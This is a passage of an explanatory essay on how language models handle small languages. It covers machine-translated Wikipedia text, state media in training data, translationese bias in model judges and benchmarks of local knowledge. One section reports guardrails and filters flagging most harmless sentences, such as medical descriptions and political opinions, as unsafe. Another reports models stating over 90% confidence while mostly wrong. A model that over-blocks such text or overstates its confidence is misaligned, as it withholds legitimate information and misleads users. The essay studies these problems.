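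On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee, which decides on opening and closing editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the committee explained that the edition had never developed a viable community and that most articles were short or unintelligible. It traced much of the nonsense first to experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later to AI tools such as Google Translate, and it worried that such text could misrepresent the language. It also noted a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Any remaining text was to go to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

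Eurac Research points out that Wikipedia can be one of the main bodies of online text in a language like Greenlandic. Developers have also often given Wikipedia extra weight in training because they regard it as clean and reliable. A translation program that learns from bad Greenlandic will produce more of it, which volunteers can then paste into the next website. This is the "doom spiral" in the magazine's headline. Nobody has shown how much of any model's bad Greenlandic came from Wikipedia, and the whole Greenlandic edition contained only tens of thousands of words. Greenland's newspapers, broadcaster and government also publish in Greenlandic, so a careful developer could find better text.

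Other editions have the same weakness. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Ladin, which some tens of thousands of people speak in the Italian Dolomites, has a Wikipedia of more than 183,000 articles but only 40 active registered users. The Northern Sámi edition has roughly 7,900 articles and 400,000 words, but many of its entries are automated notes on towns around the world. A model can learn from these notes how to write in Northern Sámi that a town is in France, but it will not learn what herders mean by *siida*.

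### When one institution supplies much of the text

Fluent speakers inside a country may also write text that does not represent its people if the state decides what they can publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this kind of text from training collections to chatbot answers in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Their main case is China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as news. They used 530,694 scripted articles and another 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's doctrine and carries officially approved news.

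They looked for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that includes 189 million Chinese documents. They listed every five-word sequence in each document and scored the overlap between lists from 0 to 1, counting 0.2 or more as a match. For two articles of equal length, a score of 0.2 means roughly a fifth of the five-word sequences are the same, enough for human readers to suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked official websites would therefore have kept most of the official wording, because other sites had copied it.

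Companies don't publish the training text of their commercial models, so the team tested the models indirectly. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of twenty-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether the models could finish them. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. A model would rarely produce ten particular words by luck, so the text was probably in the training data.

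The text could be in a collection, or in a model's memory, without changing the model's answers. To test whether it changes them, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, a Meta model that anyone can download and retrain and that had seen little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate copies on scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages, all in Chinese. Each copy then received standard alignment training in English and answered 144 questions about China. If the extra text had no effect, a copy's answer would be more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable almost 80% of the time.

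The other two training sets also made answers more favourable, but by less, so official scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the one trained on random web pages still called it autocratic. Scripted text in Chinese also shifted answers in other languages, most of all in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

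This experiment is the only step that shows training text causing a change in answers, because the researchers controlled the text. It may exaggerate the effect in real systems. The researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) that recently added documents influence models more, and that commercial developers mix such text in with everything else. The team repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1.

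With commercial models, the researchers could change only the question. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and asked nine research assistants to judge which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government, without knowing which language each had come from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. This shows that the language of the question affects the answer, but not that state media is the reason, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English.

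The team then replaced the assistants with a model judge to extend the comparison to questions about other countries. On questions about China, the answer in Chinese was more favourable to China in 69% of pairs for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. The tilt towards China also appeared on real users' questions, 822 from a public log of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

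Waight and colleagues also looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of some language, among them Estonia, Iceland, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. They asked about 134 questions on the politics of each country, in its own language and in English, and a model judged which answer was more favourable to those in power. The lower a country ranked in the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable. In the freest countries, the answers were similar in both languages or more critical in the local one.

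This is a correlation, and the 37 countries differ in much besides press freedom. Models may write blander answers in languages they know badly, and several of the least free countries use such languages, including Turkmen and Tajik. But there is little Estonian text too, and the freest countries, including Estonia, show no such tilt as a group. The result also held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison language.

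Companies have since retired the models in the paper. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports a rerun on newer models, including GPT-5.5. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more pro-government answers, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed phrases from state media far more often than the older ones. The rerun addresses the concern that the results were out of date, but because the same team used the same methods, it would repeat any flaw in the design, such as trusting a model to judge political tone in Turkmen.

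Owners and regulators also affect answers. Of nine newer models that Messing compared, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Waight and colleagues' experiment on Llama cannot separate such influences in commercial systems. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) note that a company's home region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once. Censorship can also work through the training text. Decades of censorship have removed some kinds of information from the Chinese web, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out, so developers in any country who train on Chinese pages inherit the gaps.

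Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country. The institution need not be an authoritarian state. A smaller test on vaccination schedules suggested that health authorities influence answers in the same way, which most people would welcome.

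Money can produce a similar imbalance. State outlets often leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs or sue to keep AI companies away. If a Faroese salmon company published its press releases openly and the newspaper charged for its reporting, a model would learn the company's side, in good Faroese, from a local source. That local source would then get more credibility than the evidence warrants, the opposite of a credibility deficit.

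### What the filters remove

Before pretraining, developers use filters to remove pages with insults, pornography or other unwanted material from the text they collect. Once a model is in use, separate programs called guardrails check questions and answers and block those that seem harmful. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters and three guardrails on sentences from 102,727 English web documents.

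Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and the other, the Shutterstock list, of sexual vocabulary. The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are trained classifiers that score a text for toxicity or abuse. The guardrails are Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an academic model called MD-Judge. Stranisci and colleagues looked for sentences that mention people's gender or origin and compared how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. The table gives the results for the four systems with the clearest differences.

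| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of Western and Northern Europeans less often than average. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of the sentences about Western Europeans. Since companies and researchers on different continents built the guardrails, Stranisci and colleagues doubt that the differences come from any one developer's home region.

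The percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 99.3% figure means that nearly all the flagged sentences about Central Americans contained a word on the sexual list. It does not mean that a filter deletes almost every sentence about them. Pornographic advertising that sorts women by nationality would produce this pattern, and few people would want a model to learn from it. Some regions in the comparison also had as few as 50 sentences. The gaps for women and transgender people are based on far more text, though they too may partly reflect the kinds of pages that mention these groups.

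Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, such as a description Dolma had flagged of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. They also wanted to keep political opinions and first-person testimony.

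These rates probably overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those tend to be hard. The two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but many of those agreements would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two students from one research group are also a narrow sample of human opinion. The audit still shows that the filters miss a lot. Each guardrail made thousands of "unsafe" judgements on sentences that no filter had flagged, many of them about privacy, intellectual property or politics, which the filters are not built to detect.

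The audit covered only English, so it does not show how often filters remove good text in small languages. But word lists have predictable weaknesses. In Danish and Swedish, *slut* means "end" or "finished", so an English word list would remove any Danish page that used it. A developer can write a separate list for Danish, but is less likely to write one for Northern Sámi or Faroese. Mistakes also do more harm in a small language. If a filter drops an English page about a flood, hundreds of others describe the same flood, but a violence filter might reject the only Faroese account of a pilot whale hunt in one village.

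The four filters would also not remove the nonsense in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, since nonsense about a town in France contains no slurs or sexual words. Catching it would take a filter that can judge the quality of Greenlandic text.

### Whose ratings reward the model

Alignment training adds another kind of selection by rewarding the answers that raters like. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors wrote and ranked the examples, and more than 96% of the text was in English. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after this kind of training and found that it widened gaps in how well they handled different English dialects and how closely they matched opinions in different countries, though it also improved their abilities in several languages. So alignment training can make a model more useful in a language without bringing its answers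 closer to what the language's speakers think.

Those models are now old, and model judges have taken over much of the rating. Model judges are an obvious choice for small languages because a developer can hire thousands of English readers in a week but may struggle to find ten people who can compare answers in Faroese. However, the judges learned from little text in these languages, and many multilingual judges also get their extra training from machine-translated or machine-written examples.

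Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested how this affects a judge's preferences. "Translationese" is the stiff, foreign-sounding style typical of translated text. They took 200 items from the reading-comprehension test Belebele in each of 30 languages, ten with a lot of digital text, ten with a moderate amount and ten with little. For each item, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to choose between a human-written response and a version they had machine-translated into another language and back.

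Judges often prefer whichever response comes first, so GPT-4o saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted only the pairs in which it made the same choice both times, and worked out the share in which it chose the machine version:

bias severity = (consistent choices of the machine version) ÷ (all consistent choices)

To take an invented example, if GPT-4o was consistent on 160 of the 200 Faroese pairs and chose the machine version in 48 of those, the severity would be 48 ÷ 160 = 0.30. In the actual test, severity was low in languages with plenty of text and much higher in those with little.

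Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the winning machine texts had in common. Judges tended to prefer texts whose internal representation in the model was closer to that of English, and texts that the model could more easily predict from an English translation. These are correlations, and the researchers could not trace them to particular training data. A plausible explanation is that machine-translated Faroese often follows English word order and idioms, which makes it easier to predict for a model that is much better at English than Faroese.

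The test may understate the problem for local writing. Belebele uses the same passages in all its languages, so most of its human versions are translations, and GPT-4o was mostly comparing careful human translations with machine text. An elder's account of a winter pasture, composed directly in Northern Sámi, probably differs more from the text GPT-4o tends to choose. Zhang and colleagues did not test writing of that kind, but they did test open-ended instructions and news summaries, where ordinary retraining left a marked bias in the languages with the least text.

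Zhang and colleagues retrained a judge to separate a text's meaning from its resemblance to English. Its bias was between 56% and 80% lower, depending on the test, than that of a judge with ordinary retraining. Its accuracy at picking better answers in 23 languages also rose slightly.

Without such a correction, a biased judge used in alignment training would reward the model for writing Faroese that sounds translated. If the judge selects pretraining text, it could keep a machine-translated page and reject a fisherman's blog, so the remaining text would sound even more like translation. Zhang and colleagues tested judges, not the models trained with them, so nobody knows how large these effects are in practice.

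### What the written rules cover

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat disputed questions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to be objective by default, to describe the significant views on a question fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and to state well-established facts plainly. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions and for neutral wording. It also wants Claude to say so when the evidence is clear, and to judge by evidence and reasoning even if the result contradicts an official scientific or government body.

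These rules seem reasonable, and the last could help a local newspaper that contradicts a ministry. But a model can apply them only to disputes it knows about. In the invented quarrel over the valley, the herders' account might have reached the web only in a badly translated article, or not at all. The model would then have the tax roll and no sign of disagreement, and it would be following both companies' rules if it stated as fact that the farmers came first. A rule that favours reliable sources has a similar problem, because a model has little evidence of whether a newspaper with a few thousand readers is reliable.

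Expert consensus is also difficult because it isn't always clear who counts as an expert. Experts on vaccines or the age of the Earth are easy to identify and mostly agree. On seasonal grazing, a historian who reads tax records and a herder who knows where the animals calve are experts on different parts of the question. If only published academics count as experts, the consensus in a model's answers will leave out the herder.

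Developers give guardrails their own rules, written as lists of forbidden categories. Llama Guard has 14, taken from Meta's usage policy, and MD-Judge has 66. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics and a separate label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy. Stranisci and colleagues found that 23% of Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" judgements on sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged concerned politically sensitive topics.

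One sentence in their audit accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a cover to bring large numbers of foreigners into the United States. None of the pretraining filters flagged it, but all three guardrails classified it as unsafe. One of the students wanted to keep it because deleting it would remove a political point of view. The sentence is partisan and its claim is doubtful, so a careful chatbot should not repeat it as fact. Under the companies' rules on balance, a chatbot could report that some people believe it, but a guardrail that blocks the sentence prevents this. Nobody has measured how often guardrails block one side's view of a land dispute in a language with twenty thousand speakers.

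## Tests of local knowledge

A model can give a wrong answer in Yorùbá or Basque because its command of the language is too weak (a language effect) or because it lacks the facts (a knowledge effect). Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving models quizzes.

BertaQA, an early example from 2024, is a set of trivia questions in Basque and English, some about the Basque Country and others about the wider world. Models scored about 27 points lower on the local questions. The gap may reflect missing knowledge, or the local questions may simply have been harder. Even many Basques would not know who won a regional verse-singing contest in the 1980s. To compare the two sets fairly, researchers need to separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the model.

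### Ability, difficulty and three gaps

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, borrowed such a method from educational testing. They tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The general set has 2,058 academic questions whose answers are the same everywhere. The local set comes mostly from regional exams, and native speakers kept only the questions that need local knowledge. It ranges from 73 questions for Japanese to 1,000 for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Each model answered both sets in the local language and in English.

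The method, called the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives every question a difficulty *b* and every model an ability *θ*. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. A program adjusts the abilities and difficulties until they best fit the record of right and wrong answers. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the predicted chances, so the researchers fix the average difficulty at zero.

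Each model gets a separate ability for each set in each language. A question, however, has a single difficulty, whatever language it appears in. If a model does worse on a question in Telugu than in English, the method attributes the whole difference to the model. The researchers then subtract:

GlobalGap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on them in English

LocalGap = ability on local questions in the local language − ability on them in English

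KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much worse a model does in Telugu on questions that don't require local knowledge. LocalGap combines that loss with any benefit from asking about Telugu matters in Telugu, so subtracting one from the other should leave only the benefit.

Telugu and Nepali have the least digital text of the 13 languages. Their average GlobalGap was −1.22 and their average LocalGap was −0.27, so their KnowledgeGap was −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95.

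These units are log-odds, which are easier to understand as percentages. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time in English, the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.85. Subtracting 1.22 leaves −0.37, which corresponds to 41%. A LocalGap of −0.27 would only reduce 70% to 64%. The models therefore did much worse in Telugu or Nepali than in English on general questions, but only slightly worse on local ones.

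GlobalGap was negative for every model and language in the main comparison, while KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weak command of the language hides this in the raw scores. The four commercial models, which have a better command of the languages, answered most local questions more accurately in the local language than in English. Models built in China had a particularly large KnowledgeGap in Chinese, 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the other models.

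KnowledgeGap compares two routes to a fact, so a fact that the model lacks in both languages is uninformative. It therefore does not measure the knowledge effect, despite its name.

### Whether the advantage is inflated

The calculation assumes that a question and its translation are equally hard. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 translate the local questions into English and paid native speakers to check the translations. The share with serious errors ranged from 0% for Telugu to 7% for Nepali. The researchers then dropped every question whose translation got less than full marks, so serious errors cannot explain much of the results.

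Even a faithful translation can make a question harder, for instance by spelling a festival's name in a way that is rare in English text. The two sets were also translated in opposite directions, the general questions from English and the local ones from the local language. If translation usually makes a question slightly harder, English would have an advantage on the general set and Telugu on the local set. Both errors would raise KnowledgeGap.

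The researchers also left out any model that scored 35% or less on any set, because guessing among four options gives 25%. This could bias the result either way. Removing models that do very badly on local questions in Telugu makes the language look better. But the rule also removes models that guess at local questions in both languages, whose LocalGap would be close to zero and whose KnowledgeGap would look misleadingly large. The finding applies only to models that can already work in the language, and someone using a small free model in Nepali may not have one.

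### Nigerian facts in five languages

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects more directly. Native speakers of Nigerian languages at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, such as a country's fertility rate. Each question has versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, which makes 1,500 items for each of eight models. The models write a short answer instead of choosing from a list, so guessing rarely helps, and Claude Opus 5 marks the answers against official statistics.

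The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. Comparing countries within a column shows the knowledge effect, and comparing languages within a row shows the language effect.

| Subject of the question | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

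When asked in English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK and the US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered their scores on Nigeria by another 9 points. No model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language, while the three strongest reached 66–79% on the British and American ones. The models scored almost the same on the UK and the US, although far more text exists about the US, so a country's prominence online does not seem to explain the low scores on Nigeria.

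The researchers then asked the questions in the Nigerian languages again but requested answers in English. If the models had contained the facts and only had trouble writing them in Yorùbá, accuracy should have recovered. It rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá lacks that fact. This is true of most failures, since the models answered only 20% of the questions correctly in English. But they answered only 11% correctly in Yorùbá, so they contained some facts that they did not produce in that language. The experiment rules out trouble with writing the answer but not with understanding the question, which stayed in Yorùbá.

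A more serious weakness is that 81 of the 100 Nigerian items come from a single source, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. A model's score therefore depends largely on whether it learned that survey's tables, and the test contains far fewer than 100 independent facts. The survey's final report also appeared only in 2025, perhaps too late for some of the models to have been trained on it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, scoring 9.2%, but only three questions draw on that census.

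Their extension to all 54 African countries partly answers the objection. They collected about 120 English questions for each country, taking the statistics from the World Bank and a programme of health surveys, and gave them to Claude Opus 5. The model answered 26% of the statistical questions correctly, compared with 96% on culture and 98% on politics. The researchers suggest that models rarely learn official figures because these appear in tables inside PDF reports, while most training text is ordinary prose.

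### Everyday culture, exam facts and official figures

Afri-MCQA, a 2026 test by Tonja and colleagues, led to the opposite conclusion. According to Afolabi and colleagues, it contains 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about everyday culture, which native speakers wrote in 15 African languages, and its results show that models are limited mainly by weak understanding of the languages. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kinds of facts tested. They argue that models have read a lot about African food and festivals, so poor Yorùbá can keep them from using much of what they know. Models have learned few Nigerian statistics, so poor Yorùbá has less effect on those questions.

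The paper's own table supports this. Moving from English to Yorùbá reduced the models' correct answers by the same proportion for questions about Nigeria and the UK. Correct answers about Nigeria fell from 20.1% to 11.2%, and those about the UK fell from 49.2% to 27.5%, a loss of 44% in each case.

The formulas of *The Masked Advantage* nevertheless turn these figures into a local advantage. On the log-odds scale, the drop is 0.69 for Nigeria and 0.94 for the UK, which gives a KnowledgeGap of 0.25. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows that the KnowledgeGap can be positive simply because a model knows less about local matters. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate this effect, since lucky guesses raise low scores in every language. The figure of 0.95 for Telugu and Nepali is much larger, so part of it may reflect a real advantage. The better evidence for a real advantage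 is that the commercial models answered local questions more accurately in the local language, because that comparison does not subtract one drop from another.

Results differ for widely documented facts. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, most of them now old, on the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries, in seven languages. English usually gave the best results, even for questions about a country with another main language, and it also gave the best true-or-false verdicts in the comparison by Ahmad and colleagues. Mixtral, a French model, picked the right birth year for 89% of leaders in English and 9% in Hindi, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. The researchers took their facts from English Wikipedia and translated the questions by machine, which favours English. That advantage may be realistic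 for facts such as a head of state's birthday, which English text covers well.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and licensing exams, and sorts them into four groups. Region-agnostic questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. Region-conditional questions, such as those about the voting age, have answers that vary by country. Region-anchored questions concern well-documented facts about a place, such as its major wars. Region-embedded questions concern things recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk customs and traditional instruments.

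GPT-5.5 sorted the questions and translated all of them into English. Two people who independently labelled 100 of the questions agreed with each other on 76, and with GPT-5.5 about as often, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the original language and then in English.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
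|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 / 75.5 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 72.5 / 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 / 53.8 | 38.4 / 57.6 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

All the models did worse on locally recorded facts than on well-documented ones. Among the groups in the table, the three commercial models also gained most from the original language on the locally recorded facts. Claude gained even more (8.2 points) on region-conditional questions, which the table leaves out. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, did better in English throughout, as did most of the other open models. A Nepali speaker might therefore do best to ask a leading commercial model local questions in Nepali, but a small open one in English.

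The first column of figures is odd because the commercial models did slightly better in the original language even on questions like mathematics, where *The Masked Advantage* found English ahead for every model. The two tests cover different languages and models, but their general questions were also first written in different languages. Those in *The Masked Advantage* were written in English, while those in *INCLUDE-2.0* were written in the local language, and not all the English translations were checked. In both tests, the leading models did better in the language the questions were written in, as one would expect if translation usually loses something.

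Subtracting the gain on region-agnostic questions from the gain on region-embedded ones removes this edge. Gemini gained 11.9 points from the original language on region-embedded questions and 5.6 on region-agnostic ones, a difference of 6.3. The difference was 6.4 for GPT-5.5 and 5.2 for Claude. These figures are probably the best available estimate of how much a strong model gains when people ask about local matters in the local language. They may still be too high, because names of customs and instruments are harder to translate than equations, and the models may have read some of these exam papers online in the original wording.

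Romanou and colleagues come closest to measuring the knowledge effect directly. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together did no better than chance on it, both in English and in the original language. About 14% of the questions on regional facts were dark, compared with 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria and 25% for Ethiopia. Most of the 23 models are open and many are small, so the best commercial systems may answer some of these questions correctly. The models did significantly worse than chance on about half of the dark questions for Ghana and Nigeria. Guessing would produce scores near chance, so either the models learned a common misconception or the official answer is wrong.

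### What search and local training add

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far web search helps models answer 1,064 questions on history, customs, beliefs and expressions in 11 languages, none of them small. Native speakers wrote each question from local sources and gave it one short answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 21 models, with 68% correct, and the median model got 40%. The scores are low partly because the writers tested their questions on commercial models and often revised the ones that were too easy.

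With search, GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. The researchers could not connect Gemini to the same search system. In a separate comparison, models averaged 21.1% on questions in the original language without search and 25.9% with it. Translating the questions into English raised the average to 25.5% without search, and adding search to the translated questions brought no further gain.

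Search raised accuracy far more than this in the test of BBC news stories. A search engine finds yesterday's BBC story easily, but a regional custom may appear only in a dictionary, a library catalogue or a local forum that search engines index poorly. The researchers looked for direct evidence in English for the 913 questions in other languages and found it for only 43. They also attribute the small gains partly to the models, which sometimes had the right page and failed to use it. Afolabi and colleagues recommend remedying missing Nigerian statistics by searching the official tables, which a general web search might never reach.

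Users get little warning that an answer may be wrong. When the models in *MSQA* stated more than 90% confidence in an answer, most were right only 20–50% of the time. Developers can change this. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to give a definite answer to 39% of the questions and got 22% wrong, while GPT-5.5 declined 2% and got 43% wrong. GPT-5.5 also had more correct answers, so greater caution came with fewer correct answers. Still, unavoidable ignorance looks like a weaker excuse for wrong answers when one developer's model declines so much more often.

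The other remedy is to train a model on local text. The clearest result comes from *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025), which compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version that the EstLLM project trained further on Estonian data. The further training raised the score on trivia questions, most of them specific to Estonia, from 38.5% to 58.6%. That beat the ordinary Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is almost nine times as large. The score rose from 9.9% to 81.1% on putting Estonian phrases into the right grammatical case, but only from 54.2% to 57.5% on state exams. Many exam questions are about physics or biology, where Estonian text adds little to what the model had already learned in English.

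Results elsewhere are mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic with the average of general models in the same language. The handicap of working in the local language shrank for all five. KnowledgeGap grew by 0.32 to 0.44 for the two Greek models and the Polish one but fell by 0.16 for the Persian and Arabic ones, which suggests that these two mainly gained fluency. Chen and colleagues report that CroissantLLM, a small model built for French, scored 13.1% against 3.6% for a general model of the same size. The test had only 84 French questions, so the scores represent 11 and 3 correct answers, and French, unlike small languages, has plenty of text.

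In *NaijaFacts* the two models adapted to African languages did badly. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with 8 billion parameters, answered 15% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and between 6% and 12% in the Nigerian languages. AfroLlama-V1, of the same size, ranged from 11% in English to 0% in Igbo, a language its developers had not included. N-ATLaS was also weakest in Igbo, although its developers gave it about 200,000 training examples in each of Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá. Both models started from Meta's Llama 3, but the researchers did not test plain Llama 3, so it is unclear whether the extra training helped. The comparison with Estonia suggests that the content of the training text matters. Text by Estonians is likely to mention the places and people that appear in Estonian quizzes, but examples that teach a model to converse in Igbo may never mention facts such as a fertility rate.

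### Who writes the questions

All these scores depend on sound questions. Lillepalu and Alumäe took 1,614 questions from Estonian state exams held between 2003 and 2024, and 800 more from 400 scanned cards of a quiz game, *Eesti mälumäng*. They translated none of them. To check that the test measures something useful, they asked people to compare the models' answers to open questions. People mostly preferred the models with high exam scores, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match).

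Because the questions are originally Estonian, they can reveal losses that a translated test would miss. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.8% on the trivia, down from 81.6% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer that used only English tests might not have noticed this drop.

Some Icelandic tests were made without this care. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) sampled 12 test sets used for Icelandic, and three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The worst sets were uncorrected machine translations. None of the 250 items sampled from the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, an American test of common sense, was judged valid. Fewer than a tenth were valid in MMLU, the American exam collection, though that sample had only 28 items. The sample from WinoGrande, which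 people had translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed items.

Some of the mistakes would confuse Icelandic readers. In one science question, the translation program replaced Louis Pasteur's surname with an Icelandic one, Guðmundsson. Another item was just the word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In Belebele, whose creators say they used no machine translation, one answer option was *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the human translators used a translation program. The test described earlier, of whether model judges favour translated-sounding text, took its "human-written" examples from Belebele. If translators into other languages also used such programs, some of those examples were partly machine-made.

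The reviewers knew which sets were machine translations, and they often disagreed about whether an item was flawed or severely flawed. They also did not measure how much the errors change the ranking of models. Still, bad translations can make it seriously harder to tell whether a model lacks the language or the knowledge. A model that fails a garbled Icelandic question but passes the English original appears to be weaker in Icelandic, when the fault is in the test. *The Masked Advantage* takes its general questions from a more careful multilingual version of MMLU, but any remaining errors would still affect its GlobalGap.

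Very few of these tests cover small languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* covers more languages than any earlier test of its kind, none of which covered more than 44, and it includes some small ones. It has 588 questions in Basque, 490 in Estonian, 1,663 in Obolo and 273 in Tangale, which a few hundred thousand people speak in Nigeria. It has none in Icelandic, Faroese, Greenlandic or Northern Sámi.

Even where questions exist, the results can be hard to interpret. On the Tangale questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give. The highest score, 34.1%, came from Mistral 7B, a small and much weaker model. In Galician, a close relative of Portuguese with over two million speakers, no model scored above 31.7%. Leading models read Galician well, so the low scores may come from faults in the questions or the answer key, which only someone who knows the language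 can check.

Estonia could build its test because it has state exams, a public broadcaster, a national language institute and a boxed quiz game. A community of 20,000 may have none of these in its own language. It would first have to write several hundred questions on subjects such as reindeer marks and spring pastures, agree on the answers, and keep them off the web so that models do not memorise them. In Northern Sámi, that work would probably fall to the same few teachers, journalists and translators who already write much of the language's text.

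## Concepts that translation does not carry over

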